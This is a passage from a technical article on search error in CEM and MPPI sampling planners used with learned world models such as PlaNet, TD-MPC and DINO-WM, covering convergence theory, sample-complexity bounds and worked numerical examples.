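# How far cross-entropy and MPPI sampling planners fall short of optimal plans

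## How CEM and MPPI plan, and what an optimal plan means here

The cross-entropy method (CEM) and model predictive path integral control (MPPI) are search algorithms for control problems in which an agent must choose a sequence of continuous actions, such as the torques at a robot's joints. Both draw a batch of random action sequences, predict the outcome of each with a model of the environment, and draw the next batch near the sequences that scored best. They need only the scores, not the model's derivatives, and a graphics processor can score hundreds of sequences in parallel. At the sample counts used in practice, neither method guarantees that the sequence it returns is close to the best one. The shortfall is hard to measure because the best sequence is rarely known.

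### World models and receding-horizon control

The model here is a world model, a learned network that predicts what follows from an action. The five systems that matter most below differ in what their networks predict. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced PETS, which trains an ensemble of five networks to predict a robot's physical state. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced PlaNet, an agent that works from camera images. Its latent world model compresses each observation into a short vector and predicts the next vector, so the planner never has to generate an image. *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (Hansen, Wang and Su, 2022) introduced TD-MPC, whose latent model learns only what helps to predict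 reward. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) kept that planner nearly unchanged and made the training more robust. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses no rewards. It trains a predictor on the features of DINOv2, a frozen pretrained image network, and gives the planner an image of the goal.

To plan, the agent rolls a candidate (one sampled action sequence) through the model for H steps, the planning horizon, and reduces the predicted trajectory to one number. In PETS and PlaNet that number is the sum of the predicted rewards. The TD-MPC systems add a terminal value, a learned estimate Q of the return after the last planned step:

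$$\hat J(\mathbf a)=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t R(z_t,a_t)+\gamma^H Q(z_H,a_H)$$

Here z is the latent state, R the predicted reward, and γ a discount factor just under 1. DINO-WM instead uses a cost, $C=\lVert\hat z_H-z_g\rVert^2$, which is the squared distance between the features predicted for the end of the plan and those of the goal image. A cost is a score with the sign flipped, so what follows applies to both.

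Under receding-horizon control, also called model predictive control, the agent executes only the first part of the plan, observes the result, and plans again from there. PETS, PlaNet and both TD-MPC systems execute a single action before replanning. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which plans towards goal images much as DINO-WM does, executes the first K actions. The usual reason for stopping early, which the paper also gives, is that the model takes its own predictions as input, so errors accumulate as the rollout gets longer.

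Replanning reduces the effect of a bad plan. If the last two actions of a five-step plan are poor, the agent replaces them before executing them. A plan can therefore score well below the best one without hurting the agent's performance much, provided its first action is good. But two plans with nearly equal scores may start with quite different actions.

Successive planning calls solve nearly the same problem, so a planner can use a warm start, which begins the search from the previous plan shifted by the steps already executed. Hansen and colleagues do this in TD-MPC to save iterations, but they reset the variance to a large value each time so that the search can still move away from the old plan. Hafner and colleagues decided against warm starts in PlaNet, also to avoid local optima.

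### One planning call of CEM

CEM maintains a sampling distribution, the Gaussian from which it draws candidates. Each of the H × d action values (d being the number of values in one action) has its own mean and standard deviation, and the values are independent of each other. A planning call in PlaNet runs like this:

1. Set every mean μ to 0 and every standard deviation σ to 1.
2. Draw J = 1,000 candidates.
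3. Roll each candidate through the world model for H = 12 steps and add up the predicted rewards.
4. Keep the K = 100 candidates with the highest totals, the elites.
5. Refit the Gaussian to the elites.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until ten rounds are complete, then return the mean for the current time step as the action.

The refit in step 5, for each action value separately, is

$$\mu\leftarrow\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}a^{(k)},\qquad \sigma\leftarrow\sqrt{\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(a^{(k)}-\mu\bigr)^2}$$

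where k runs over the elites. (This is the common form. Hafner and colleagues use the average absolute deviation for σ, which behaves much the same.) One round of sampling, scoring and refitting is an iteration, and candidates times iterations gives the sample budget, 10,000 for PlaNet. Someone who stopped after the first round and took the single best candidate would be doing random shooting.

The elites in CEM resemble each other more than the sequences in the full batch do, so σ tends to shrink with every iteration. Once σ is small, the search can no longer reach distant sequences, even if they are better. If the early batches contained nothing from the best region, CEM will probably converge to a worse one.

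PlaNet's planner also returns a mean, which may not resemble any candidate the model has scored. If a cart can pass an obstacle on either side and the elites split evenly between left and right, their mean steers the cart straight at the obstacle. Further iterations usually break the tie, but until then a Gaussian with one peak and independent coordinates cannot represent "all left or all right".

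### One planning call of MPPI

MPPI, which Hansen and colleagues credit to Williams, Aldrich and Theodorou (2015), replaces the sharp cut between elites and the rest with a smooth weighting. In the textbook form every candidate counts. Candidate i, with cost $C_i$, receives the weight

$$w_i=\frac{\exp(-C_i/\lambda)}{\sum_j\exp(-C_j/\lambda)}$$

and the new mean is the weighted average $\mu\leftarrow\sum_i w_i\,a^{(i)}$. The temperature λ sets how strongly cost matters. Textbook MPPI keeps the spread of the samples fixed, and it often makes just one such update per time step and lets the warm start carry progress forward.

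An example with a single action value shows how MPPI differs from CEM. Three candidates, 0.2, 0.6 and −1.0, have costs 1, 2 and 4. At λ = 1, MPPI gives them weights of about 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035, and the new mean is 0.26. At λ = 10, the weights are nearly equal, and the worst candidate pulls the mean down to almost exactly 0. At λ = 0.1, the lowest-cost candidate gets practically all the weight, and the mean is 0.2. CEM with two elites would average the first two candidates to get 0.4.

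The planner in TD-MPC is called MPPI but borrows heavily from CEM. It keeps only the 64 candidates with the highest predicted return φ, weights them by $\exp(\tau\varphi)$, and refits both the mean and the standard deviation σ with those weights. Hansen and colleagues call τ a temperature, but it multiplies the return, whereas λ divides the cost, so a larger τ makes the weighting sharper. Their setting of τ = 0.5 corresponds to λ = 2. The planner repeats this for several iterations, keeps σ from falling below a set minimum, and mixes in candidates from a learned policy, a network that proposes actions directly. It then samples the action from the final Gaussian instead of taking the mean. Their table of related methods lists TD-MPC as "CEM w/ policy". Results on "MPPI" from the TD-MPC family are therefore about this hybrid and may not apply to the textbook algorithm.

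### How large the search is

The difficulty of the search depends heavily on the sequence dimension D, the number of values the planner must choose:

$$D=H\times d$$

The simulated dog, one of the hardest bodies on which Hansen and colleagues test TD-MPC2, takes 38 action values per step. With H = 3, the planner chooses 3 × 38 = 114 numbers in every planning call. The original TD-MPC planned five steps ahead for the same body, so it chose 190 numbers per call.

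In Push-T, the agent uses two-dimensional actions to push a T-shaped block across a table to a target pose. Zhou and colleagues sample goals that can be reached within 25 steps, and a plan that covers all 25 has D = 25 × 2 = 50. If the model takes five consecutive actions as one ten-value input, five calls cover the whole plan, with H = 5 and d = 10. Bundling actions saves computation and reduces how many times the model's output is fed back into it, but the planner still has to choose D = 50 numbers.

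If a good plan needed every value to fall in the correct half of its range, a uniformly random sequence would qualify about once in 10^15 draws for D = 50 and once in 2 × 10^34 for D = 114. Real tasks are far easier, since many values hardly matter and many related plans are good. Random sampling alone still wouldn't find a good plan, so the planners rely on the scores from each iteration to decide where to sample in the next.

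The published settings look modest against those numbers.

| System | Source | Planner | Candidates per iteration | Iterations | Elites | Horizon H | Warm start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PETS | Chua and colleagues | CEM | 500 | 5 | – | – | – |
| PlaNet | Hafner and colleagues | CEM | 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 12 | No |
| TD-MPC | Hansen and colleagues | MPPI variant | 512, plus 5% from the policy | 6 (dog and image tasks 8, humanoid 12) | 64 | 5 | Yes |
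| TD-MPC2 | Hansen and colleagues | MPPI variant | 512, with 24 from the policy | 6 (8 if d ≥ 20) | 64 | 3 | Yes |
| DINO-WM | Zhou and colleagues | CEM | – | – | – | – | – |

A dash marks a value that the PETS paper omits or that *DINO-WM* gives only in an appendix. The PETS figures come from a test on the half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot, using the true simulator instead of the learned model.

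PETS scores 2,500 sequences per planning call in that test, PlaNet 10,000, and the two TD-MPC systems a little over 3,000 on most tasks. On the dog, TD-MPC2 scores about 4,100 and refits 114 means and 114 standard deviations from 64 elites. Modeling how the 114 values vary together would require a Gaussian covariance matrix with 6,555 separate entries, far more than 64 elites could determine, so treating the values as independent is close to necessary at this budget.

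The horizons in the table are not directly comparable because the number of simulator steps per model step varies. PlaNet repeats each chosen action between two and eight times, depending on the task, so its 12 model steps cover 24 simulator steps for the walking robot and 96 for the cart with a pole. TD-MPC2's three model steps cover six simulator steps on the same family of tasks. TD-MPC2 can use such a short horizon because its terminal value estimates the return from all later steps.

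### Three ways to miss the best plan

"The optimal plan" could mean the action sequence that the model scores highest, the one that earns the most reward in the real environment over H steps, or the one that leaves the agent best off in the long run. These three usually differ. Suppose only four plans exist, with the values below, and the agent acts as well as it can after step H.

| Plan | Model's score over H steps | Real return over H steps | Real return including what follows |
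|---|---|---|---|
| W | 7 | 5 | 10 |
| X | 9 | 6 | 12 |
| Y | 6 | 8 | 15 |
| Z | 5 | 4 | 20 |

The planner samples W, Y and Z but not X, and returns W. The agent gets 10 when it could have gotten 20, and three separate faults account for the difference.

Search error is the long-run return lost when the planner misses a sequence that the model scores higher than the one it chose. Here the planner chose W, which the model scores at 7, and missed X, which scores 9. Finding X would have raised the long-run return from 10 to 12, so the search error is 2.

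Ranking error is the loss that results when the model scores a sequence higher than one that does better in the real environment. A perfect search would return X, although over the same H steps Y earns 8 in the real environment and X earns only 6. In the long run, the loss is 15 − 12 = 3.

Truncation error is the loss that arises because the score covers only H steps and the value of what comes after is estimated wrongly. Even with a perfect model, Y would score higher than Z over H steps, but Z is worth 5 more once later steps are counted.

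With J for the last column, the whole gap is

$$J(Z)-J(W)=\underbrace{J(Z)-J(Y)}_{\text{truncation: }5}+\underbrace{J(Y)-J(X)}_{\text{ranking: }3}+\underbrace{J(X)-J(W)}_{\text{search: }2}=10$$

Parts of the total can be negative, even though the total cannot. If X were worth 8 in the last column instead of 12, the planner would still fall short by 2 in the model's score, but finding X would lower the real return from 10 to 8. Because the weak search missed X, the agent would avoid a loss caused by the model's mistake. Reports of search error should therefore state whether it is measured in the model's score, where it is zero or positive, or in real return, where it can have either sign.

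The boundaries between the three depend on how the score is designed. A perfect terminal value would eliminate truncation error, since the score would then include everything after step H. A learned value reduces that error only as far as Q is accurate. DINO-WM has a source of ranking error that reward-based systems lack, because the distance between image features may not track progress on the task even if the predictions are flawless. For example, a block in the right place at the wrong angle may look closer to the goal than it is.

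Search error shows how thoroughly a system built to minimise a cost at run time actually does so. If it is large, the agent's behaviour depends on how the sampler searches as well as on the objective, and a better planner could change that behaviour without retraining. The change could be for the worse if the objective is faulty, because a planner that only partly optimises it will expose less of the fault than one that optimises it fully. Hansen and colleagues list misspecified rewards among the risks of their own system.

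### Why the evidence runs in one direction

Measuring search error directly would require the model's best score, $\hat J^*$, and for a neural network over 50 or 114 continuous values no practical method finds it. Trying just ten levels per value would mean 10^50 sequences for Push-T. What researchers can do is freeze the model, run a second and stronger planner from the same state, and compare. If P is the plan of the ordinary planner and S the plan of the stronger one, then

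$$\hat J^*-\hat J(P)\;\ge\;\hat J(S)-\hat J(P)$$

because no plan can score above the maximum. When S beats P by 2 points, the ordinary planner misses at least 2 points, and possibly many more. That conclusion holds however the stronger planner works and whether or not it is itself any good in absolute terms.

When the stronger planner finds nothing better, the right-hand side is zero or negative and the inequality gives almost no information about the gap. P may be optimal, or both planners may have got stuck in the same place, which is quite likely if the "stronger" one is the same algorithm with more samples from the same starting Gaussian. A null result is stronger evidence when the second planner starts from many scattered points or uses a different search method. A gradient-based planner, for instance, improves an action sequence by differentiating the model's score with respect to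 the actions. Even then, a null result only makes a large gap less plausible.

Only in a few cases can one measure or bound how far a plan falls short of the optimum. If the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic, textbook methods compute the exact optimum, and one can compare a sampling planner's result with it. Goal-image costs such as DINO-WM's allow a cruder check. Because a squared distance cannot be negative, a plan with predicted cost 0.3 is at most 0.3 worse than the best plan under the model. However, feature distances have no natural scale, so 0.3 might be a tiny fraction of the distance from start to goal or most of it.

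The comparison also has to keep everything else the same. Many models are random, so the highest of several thousand noisy scores tends to belong to a lucky candidate. Hafner and colleagues score each candidate in PlaNet on a single sampled trajectory, while Chua and colleagues average over 20 simulated particles in PETS. A fair test would rescore both final plans on fresh samples. Training is a bigger complication, because an agent that learns with a stronger planner visits different states and ends up with a different world model. The difference in return between agents trained with different planners therefore combines the effects of better search and better learning.

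## What theory predicts about the gap

Theoretical work on CEM and MPPI deals almost entirely with search error. A planner can fall short because its update rule would miss the best plan even with infinitely many candidates, or because it samples too few candidates to carry out that rule accurately. In this section, J is the cost the model assigns to an action sequence, so lower is better.

### MPPI with unlimited samples

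Homburger, Messerer and colleagues (2025), in *Optimality and Suboptimality of MPPI Control in Stochastic and Deterministic Settings*, worked out what MPPI returns when the number of candidates is infinite. Their cost has two parts: an arbitrary cost S on the predicted states and a quadratic penalty on the actions. MPPI weights its Gaussian samples by exp(−S/λ). The Gaussian density has a quadratic term of its own, and when the sampling noise matches the action penalty, density times weight is proportional to exp(−J/λ). The update therefore returns the average

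$$U_{\text{MPPI}}(\beta)=\frac{\int U\,e^{-J(U)/(\beta^2\lambda)}\,dU}{\int e^{-J(U)/(\beta^2\lambda)}\,dU}$$

where β scales the standard deviation of the noise, and the temperature β²λ shrinks along with it. A small β concentrates the average near the minimum.

They prove that the distance between the returned controls and the optimal ones shrinks as β², and the excess cost as β⁴. Halving the noise therefore cuts the control error by a factor of 4 and the excess cost by a factor of 16. The excess cost shrinks faster because the cost is flat at its lowest point, so a control error of size e raises it roughly in proportion to e². The theorem assumes that the actions have no limits, that J is continuously differentiable with a single global minimum, and that J curves upwards in every direction there. The proof needs slightly more, because it relies on a classical lemma about integrals of real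 analytic functions, which equal their Taylor series around every point.

A case with one action value shows where the error comes from. Let

$$J(u)=\tfrac12cu^2+\tfrac16ku^3$$

near the minimum at 0, plus a small quartic term that keeps the integrals finite. Write τ = β²λ for the temperature (TD-MPC's τ is an inverse temperature, so the two should not be confused). Without the cubic term, exp(−J/τ) is a bell curve with variance τ/c. Treating the cubic term as a small correction gives

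$$E[u]\approx-\frac{k}{6\tau}E[u^4]=-\frac{k}{6\tau}\cdot\frac{3\tau^2}{c^2}=-\frac{k\tau}{2c^2}$$

and an excess cost of

$$\frac c2\left(\frac{k\tau}{2c^2}\right)^2=\frac{k^2\tau^2}{8c^3}.$$

For c = k = 1 and τ = 0.1, the bias is −0.05 and the excess cost is 0.00125. The cost rises faster on the positive side, so samples there get less weight and the average falls on the flatter side. When k = 0, the cost is symmetric and the bias is zero at any temperature. If the cost is a sum of 114 such terms, one for each value in a three-step plan for the simulated dog, the excess is 114 times as large, about 0.14.

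Repeating the update at the same β does not remove this bias. In the algorithm that Homburger and colleagues analyse, a correction term keeps the average the same wherever the samples are centred, so only a smaller β reduces the bias. Their deterministic variant multiplies β by √½ in every iteration. Eventually, each iteration halves the control error and reduces the excess cost to a quarter of its previous value.

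One test of the predicted rates uses a fourth-degree polynomial with its minimum J = 0 at u = 0, a second valley with J = ¼ at u = −½, and a hump of height 2 near u = −¼. The errors follow the predicted rates once β is small enough that the second valley has little effect. Those conditions give J = 480u⁴ + 484u³ + 123u², which can be used to calculate how small β has to be. At temperature τ = 0.25, the second valley still holds about 27% of the weight, and MPPI returns roughly u = −0.14, on the side of the hump, where the cost is about 1.3, compared with 0.25 at the bottom of the second valley. At τ = 0.025, the second valley's share is about 5 in 100,000 and the answer is off by only 0.0006. The β² law therefore describes the last stage of the search and can be badly wrong at a temperature chosen for other reasons.

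Their second example is a two-step problem with the asymmetric final cost (x − 1)⁶ + x. They ran it with two systems, one in which the action adds directly to the state and one in which it passes through an arctangent. With ten iterations of shrinking β and ample samples, the iterates converged to the deterministic optimum in both. Standard MPPI, which corresponds to the first iterate, did not reach that optimum in either system. In the additive system, it instead found the best feedback policy for a problem in which the noise is a real disturbance. In the arctangent system, it did not solve that problem either. Part of MPPI's gap on a deterministic model therefore comes from treating its own exploration noise as part of the environment.

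### Two equally good plans

The theorem does not cover a cost with two equal minima, such as J(u) = (u² − 1)². The best actions are −1 and 1, both with cost 0. If MPPI samples symmetrically around 0, each candidate u is matched by −u with the same weight, so the update returns u = 0, which has cost 1 and is the worst point between the two minima. Lowering the temperature does not help. Fiedler and Borghi (2026), in *Semi-global Convergence and Finite-Sample Error Bounds for Model Predictive Path Integral Control*, call this averaging problem well known and restrict their own theorems to costs with a unique minimum.

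The textbook form of MPPI, which has no correction term, can escape if the mean starts slightly off centre. At very low temperature, only candidates at −1 and 1 carry weight, and their shares depend on how close each is to the current mean m. One update with noise σ then gives

$$m\leftarrow\tanh(m/\sigma^2).$$

With σ = 0.5, any small offset from 0 grows until the mean is within 0.001 of 1 or −1. With σ of 1 or more, the iteration moves the mean towards 0 from any starting point. Wide noise helps a planner find distant valleys, but here it also keeps the mean between them.

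CEM with unlimited samples gets stuck in a similar way. Starting from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best 10% of candidates lie in two bands, about 0.89 to 1.10 away on either side of 0. The refit Gaussian has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.99, so the next iteration is almost the same, and CEM neither moves to one side nor converges.

With a finite number of elites, chance breaks the tie slowly. With a hundred elites, the mean shifts randomly by about 0.1 per iteration, so after ten iterations it would typically be about 0.3 from the centre, where the cost is still 0.83. A difference in quality between the two plans breaks the tie much faster. If one valley floor is 0.16 higher than the other, all the elites in the first iteration come from the lower valley. Returning the best candidate found, which is an option in Maes and colleagues' pseudocode for CEM, avoids the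 problem altogether.

Another remedy is to search from several centres. Inoue, Huang and Kalise (2026), in *Consensus-Based Optimization of Path-Integral Free Energy for Model Predictive Control*, describe standard MPPI as a local search around one nominal sequence and replace that sequence with a group of interacting ones. They compared the methods on obstacle navigation, pendulum swing-up and a planar arm, with equal numbers of rollouts. At high temperatures, their method reached lower free energy, a smoothed version of the cost, than both MPPI and MPPI restarted from several points. MPPI had therefore not found the minimum of the smoothed cost, though the comparison does not measure how much lower the cost of the executed plans was.

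### Dimension and the value of iterating

Suppose a plan has D action values, each between −1 and 1, and the best value of each is at least 0.25 from the ends of the range. A uniform sample is within 0.25 of the optimum in any one coordinate with probability 0.5/2 = 0.25, and in all D coordinates with probability 0.25^D. This probability is about 10^-9 for D = 15 (three steps of five values each) and about 10^-69 for the dog's 114 values.

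If random shooting draws 4,096 uniform samples, a realistic budget, and the optimum is at the centre of the range, then on average one sample falls within h of the optimum in every coordinate when 4096·h^D = 1, where h is a fraction of half the range. This gives h = 0.57 at D = 15 and 0.93 at D = 114. At D = 114, being within h of the optimum allows 93% of the range in each coordinate, so the closest sample is hardly better than a random guess.

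CEM doesn't have to hit the optimum by luck, because the elites show which direction is downhill. A linear slope with no bottom, where moving further always lowers the cost, makes the progress per iteration easy to calculate. Take one action value, 10% elites (the share in PlaNet and in LeWorldModel) and unlimited samples. The best tenth of a standard Gaussian lies beyond 1.28 standard deviations, has a mean of 1.755 and a standard deviation of 0.411. So the first iteration moves the mean by 1.755σ and shrinks σ to 0.411σ, the second moves it by 1.755 × 0.411σ, and so on. The total can never exceed

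$$1.755\,\sigma\,(1+0.411+0.411^2+\dots)=\frac{1.755\,\sigma}{1-0.411}\approx2.98\,\sigma.$$

However long it runs, CEM stops about three initial standard deviations from where it started, although the cost is still falling.

Now let all D coordinates share the slope equally. The cost depends only on the sum of the coordinates, and the elites are on average 1.755σ further along that one direction, which is 1.755σ/√D per coordinate. Their variance along the slope drops to 0.169 of its old value and stays the same in every other direction. CEM fits each coordinate separately, so it spreads this loss evenly and multiplies every variance by 1 − 0.831/D. After n iterations each coordinate has moved

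$$m_n=\frac{1.755\,\sigma}{\sqrt D}\cdot\frac{1-r^n}{1-r},\qquad r=\sqrt{1-\frac{0.831}{D}}.$$

The table gives this distance in initial standard deviations.

| Sequence dimension D | 1 iteration | 6 iterations | 10 iterations | 30 iterations | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.76 | 2.97 | 2.98 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| 15 | 0.45 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 9.3 | 16 |
| 114 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 1.6 | 4.7 | 45 |

The search narrows too soon with one coordinate and barely narrows with 114. At D = 114 it could eventually move far, but six iterations shift the mean of each coordinate by only about one standard deviation. It needs 16 iterations to cover the distance that D = 15 covers in six. If σ starts at 1 and the actions run from −1 to 1, six iterations at D = 114 take the mean from the centre almost to the edge, assuming infinitely many samples. With 64 elites, the number TD-MPC2 keeps, the average of each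 coordinate also has a random error of about σ/√64 = 0.125σ per iteration, compared with real progress of 0.164σ. Over six iterations, the mean moves 0.98 plus or minus about 0.3.

A slope shared equally among all 114 values is a hard case for CEM. If only one value mattered, CEM would adjust it as quickly as in the first row. Warm starts also help, because an action added at the end of a three-step plan goes through three planning calls before the agent executes it. At six iterations per call, the action gets 18 iterations, provided the problem changes little between calls.

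### Convergence results for CEM

The travel limit can make CEM converge prematurely even on a convex, noise-free cost with a single minimum. For example, suppose J(u) = |u − 5| and CEM starts at mean 0 with σ = 1. Almost no candidates fall beyond 5, so the sampled costs fall linearly with u, and CEM stops near u = 2.98 with an excess cost of about 2. No practical increase in the number of samples would change this.

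*Cross-Entropy method*, a paper on convergence problems in extended uses of the algorithm, points out that attempted convergence proofs assume a deterministic objective and a family of sampling distributions that can concentrate on the optimum. Its two counterexamples show that the classical method can fail without these assumptions. The example above satisfies both, since a Gaussian can shrink onto any point, but CEM still fails, so the assumptions do not guarantee convergence for the version of CEM that planners use.

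Stronger guarantees exist for modified algorithms. *A Cross Entropy based Optimization Algorithm with Global Convergence Guarantees* (2018) proves that a stochastic-approximation version of CEM converges almost surely, and gives conditions under which it reaches the global maximum for a particular class of functions. These guarantees apply as the algorithm keeps running, and do not bound the error of a planner that refits a Gaussian six or ten times and then acts. Maes and colleagues claim no guarantee for their planner, which runs 30 iterations of 300 candidates. They warn that CEM may miss the global optimum when the cost is not convex, and that large action spaces make it harder to use.

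The usual remedies keep the distribution from shrinking too far. TD-MPC sets a minimum σ, which removes the limit on how far the mean can travel. On a slope with 10% elites and unlimited samples, each iteration moves the mean by at least 1.755 times that minimum. Textbook MPPI never shrinks its noise. When *Inferring Smooth Control* (2022) added covariance updates to MPPI in an ablation with 20 random seeds, the spread of the samples quickly collapsed and control got worse. But holding the covariance constant in the paper's own two methods also reduced performance overall. Whether adapting the covariance helps seems to depend on how strongly the planner favors its best candidates.

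### How many candidates MPPI needs

On a linear slope, MPPI's average can never lie farther along the slope than its best candidate, which is typically about 3σ along it when there are 512 candidates. At D = 114, that candidate also lies about 10.6σ away perpendicular to the slope, because every coordinate is random. At very low temperature, MPPI's average would include all of that perpendicular noise. A higher temperature reduces the noise by averaging over more candidates, but it increases the bias described earlier.

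Yoon, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling Complexity of Path Integral Methods for Trajectory Optimization*, bound this sampling error for general nonlinear systems. Path integral control is the family of methods from which MPPI comes, and it estimates the optimal control as a ratio of two averages. For N candidates, the probability that one component of the weighted noise is off by at least ε is at most

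$$\frac{1+\sqrt2}{N\varepsilon^2}\exp\left(\frac{2E[S]}{\lambda}\right)$$

where E[S] is the expected cost of the random rollouts. An error of 0.1 with a 5% risk then takes about 4,800·exp(2E[S]/λ) candidates. The planner's need for samples grows exponentially with the cost of its typical guess, at least according to this bound, so a good nominal plan saves a great deal.

They apply it to a simulated drone whose velocity is multiplied by 1 + a at every step. As the horizon grows from 50 to 150 steps, the count rises from 5,789 to 6,793 with strong damping (a = −0.5), from 22,203 to 1,058,089 with weak damping (a = −0.1), and from 1.9 billion to 2.4 × 10^128 with no damping. Another condition, on the average weight, sets a minimum of 18,444, which replaces both strong-damping counts. For an unstable linear system, the expected cost grows exponentially with the horizon, so the bound grows doubly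 exponentially.

These sample counts, including the 10^128, come from an upper bound rather than from measurements. In the undamped cases, the allowed error in the average weight is larger than the weight itself. This violates one of the theorem's assumptions, so the figures for those cases aren't valid guarantees. The bound is also loose. Adding 10 to the cost of every rollout leaves MPPI's weights unchanged, but at λ = 1 it multiplies the bound by e^20, nearly 500 million. The simulations do support the direction of the effect. With 10,000 rollouts and 40 steps, the damped drone flew close to the shortest path, and its flight got worse as *a* increased.

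Theory gives a much milder result for linear systems with quadratic cost, where the Riccati equation gives the exact optimum. Patil, Hanasusanto and Tanaka (2024) study how far path integral control falls short of that optimum in *Discrete-Time Stochastic LQR via Path Integral Control and Its Sample Complexity Analysis*. The thesis *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025), in a chapter on the same subject, finds that the number of samples needed grows only logarithmically with the dimension of the control input.

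This result may still be consistent with the trouble at D = 114, because the logarithm is of the number of components in a single control input, not in the whole sequence. The estimate also divides by the average weight, which may fall exponentially as the sequence gets longer.

A quadratic cost shows how quickly the weights concentrate on a few candidates as the dimension D grows. Suppose J = ½‖u‖², λ = 1, and candidates are drawn from a Gaussian with σ = 1 centred on the optimum. The average weight is then 2^(−D/2), or 0.006 at D = 15 and 7 × 10^-18 at D = 114. The effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares, measures how many candidates contribute to the average. With many samples, it is about 12% of the total at D = 15 and 8 × 10^-8 of the total at D = 114. In a batch of 512 at D = 114, one or a few candidates carry most of the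 weight, even though the search started at the optimum. Raising λ to 7.5 increases the effective share at D = 114 to about 46%.

Fiedler and Borghi prove convergence for costs that may be neither convex nor smooth. They study the plain iteration with fixed noise, and assume that the global minimum is unique and clearly lower than anything far from it. With unlimited samples, MPPI gets close to that minimum from any starting point within a chosen radius r, provided the temperature is low enough for that r. Getting within ε takes log₂(2r/ε) iterations, so going from r = 4 to ε = 0.5 takes four. They build on *From Consensus-Based Optimization to Evolution Strategies* (2026), which proves global convergence for Consensus Hopping, a scheme that is the same iteration as MPPI when samples are unlimited.

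In this example, the best valley is at 0 and a worse one is at 3. With σ = 0.35 and a start at 4, the mean settled in the worse valley at every temperature tested. With σ = 1, it approached the best valley from all three starting points. More noise helps here, unlike in the case with two equal minima.

For finite samples the sufficient number is far less encouraging. Fiedler and Borghi assume that the cost near the minimum lies between two quadratic bowls. If those bowls have equal curvature and σ = 1, the main factor in their bound is

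$$\left(\frac{384\,D}{\varepsilon^2}\right)^{D/2}.$$

For ε = 0.5, the bound is about 5 × 10^32 at D = 15 and 10^299 at D = 114. It is again sufficient but not necessary. It covers every cost that meets the assumptions, and the very low temperature it uses is unnecessary for a simple bowl-shaped cost, where MPPI has no bias at any temperature. They note that quadratic costs allow a more tailored analysis.

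### The shape of the noise

On a quadratic cost with curvature matrix A, one MPPI update with unlimited samples and noise covariance Σ multiplies the error by

$$\left(I+\Sigma A/\lambda\right)^{-1}.$$

If σ²/λ = 0.1 in every direction, each iteration leaves 1/11 of the error where the curvature is 100 and 1/1.1 of it where the curvature is 1. After six iterations, almost no error remains in the steep direction, but 56% remains in the flat one. Larger noise everywhere would speed up convergence in the flat direction but waste more candidates in the steep one. Noise with a covariance proportional to the inverse of A makes all directions converge equally fast.

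*CoVO-MPC*, a 2024 paper by Yi, Pan and colleagues, develops a theory of sampling-based control and of the best covariance for it. Fiedler and Borghi count it among analyses of restricted classes of problem, such as those with quadratic costs. *Hybrid Feedback Sampling for Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control* (2026) connects the CoVO covariance to classical control. On linear problems, sampling through a linear feedback law reproduces the CoVO distribution in the limit of zero temperature and unlimited samples, provided the sampling is centred on the optimal controls. *Beyond Pure Sampling* (2026) argues on geometric grounds for using the inverse of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) as the covariance, because the noise is then wide where the cost is flat and narrow where it is steep.

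A planner that uses this covariance has to differentiate the model instead of estimating the covariance from a few dozen elites. Homburger and colleagues estimate that one gradient takes about as much computation as three evaluations of the cost function, and second derivatives usually take more. The benefit depends on the curvature being similar across the region the planner samples, and it may not be in a learned model.

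### Assumptions that learned models break

Action limits change how fast MPPI's error shrinks. Suppose the best action is full torque, u = 1, and the cost falls with slope g up to that limit. All the samples then lie on one side of the optimum, and the average action weighted by exp(−J/τ) is 1 − τ/g. The excess cost is therefore τ, which is proportional to β² instead of β⁴. At τ = 0.1, the excess cost is 0.1, compared with 0.00125 in the earlier smooth valley example. If the planner instead clips oversized samples only when it scores them, every value above 1 gets the same cost and the minimum is no longer unique.

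The best plan may also not be unique for other reasons. A block can often be pushed to its goal from either side, and many action values hardly affect the result. Directions in which the cost stays flat violate the requirement that it curve upwards in every direction. The theory allows near-ties, but Fiedler and Borghi's temperature threshold depends on how much better the best plan is than the rest, so a small difference requires a very low temperature and, in their bound, more samples.

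The score may also differ from the one assumed in the theorems. Networks built from rectified linear units have kinks, so theory that assumes smoothness doesn't cover them, but Fiedler and Borghi's theory allows kinks. PlaNet scores each candidate on one random trajectory, whereas the CEM proofs assume a deterministic score. Homburger and colleagues' formula requires an action penalty matched to the sampling noise, which neither PlaNet's sum of predicted rewards nor DINO-WM's distance to a goal image includes.

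Even where the assumptions hold, calculating a numerical bound requires knowing the curvature at the optimum, the distance to it, and how much better it is than other plans. Fiedler and Borghi do not claim that these constants are easy to find. For a neural network, estimating them would require finding the optimum first.

Most of the theory also leaves out what happens when the agent acts and replans. *Adaptive MPPI with Online Disturbance Covariance Estimation* (2026) notes that most results on MPPI concern sampling accuracy, optimiser convergence or a single planning update. Replanning may undo the error of a single update or repeat the same bias every time. The bounds above do not determine which happens, so they cannot be converted into lost reward.

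## Sample budgets and iterations: tests in PlaNet and with exact simulators

Experiments can measure how much reward an agent loses because its planner searches too little, which the theoretical bounds do not determine. In the cleanest experiments, the planner rolls out candidate plans in the simulator that serves as the environment, instead of in a learned world model. Each candidate's score is then its real return over H steps, which eliminates ranking error.

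With an exact simulator, search error and truncation error remain. If H and the reward stay fixed while the sample budget changes, the best sequence stays the same, so a change in return reflects how well the planner searches. An exact simulator also needs no training, so a stronger planner cannot benefit by collecting better training data.

However, more search does not always increase return. In the earlier example with four plans, a perfect search with an exact model would choose Y, but a planner that happened to sample only Z would do better in the long run. Truncation error can therefore hide search error, so a curve of return against budget measures search error only indirectly.

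### PlaNet's planner with the true dynamics

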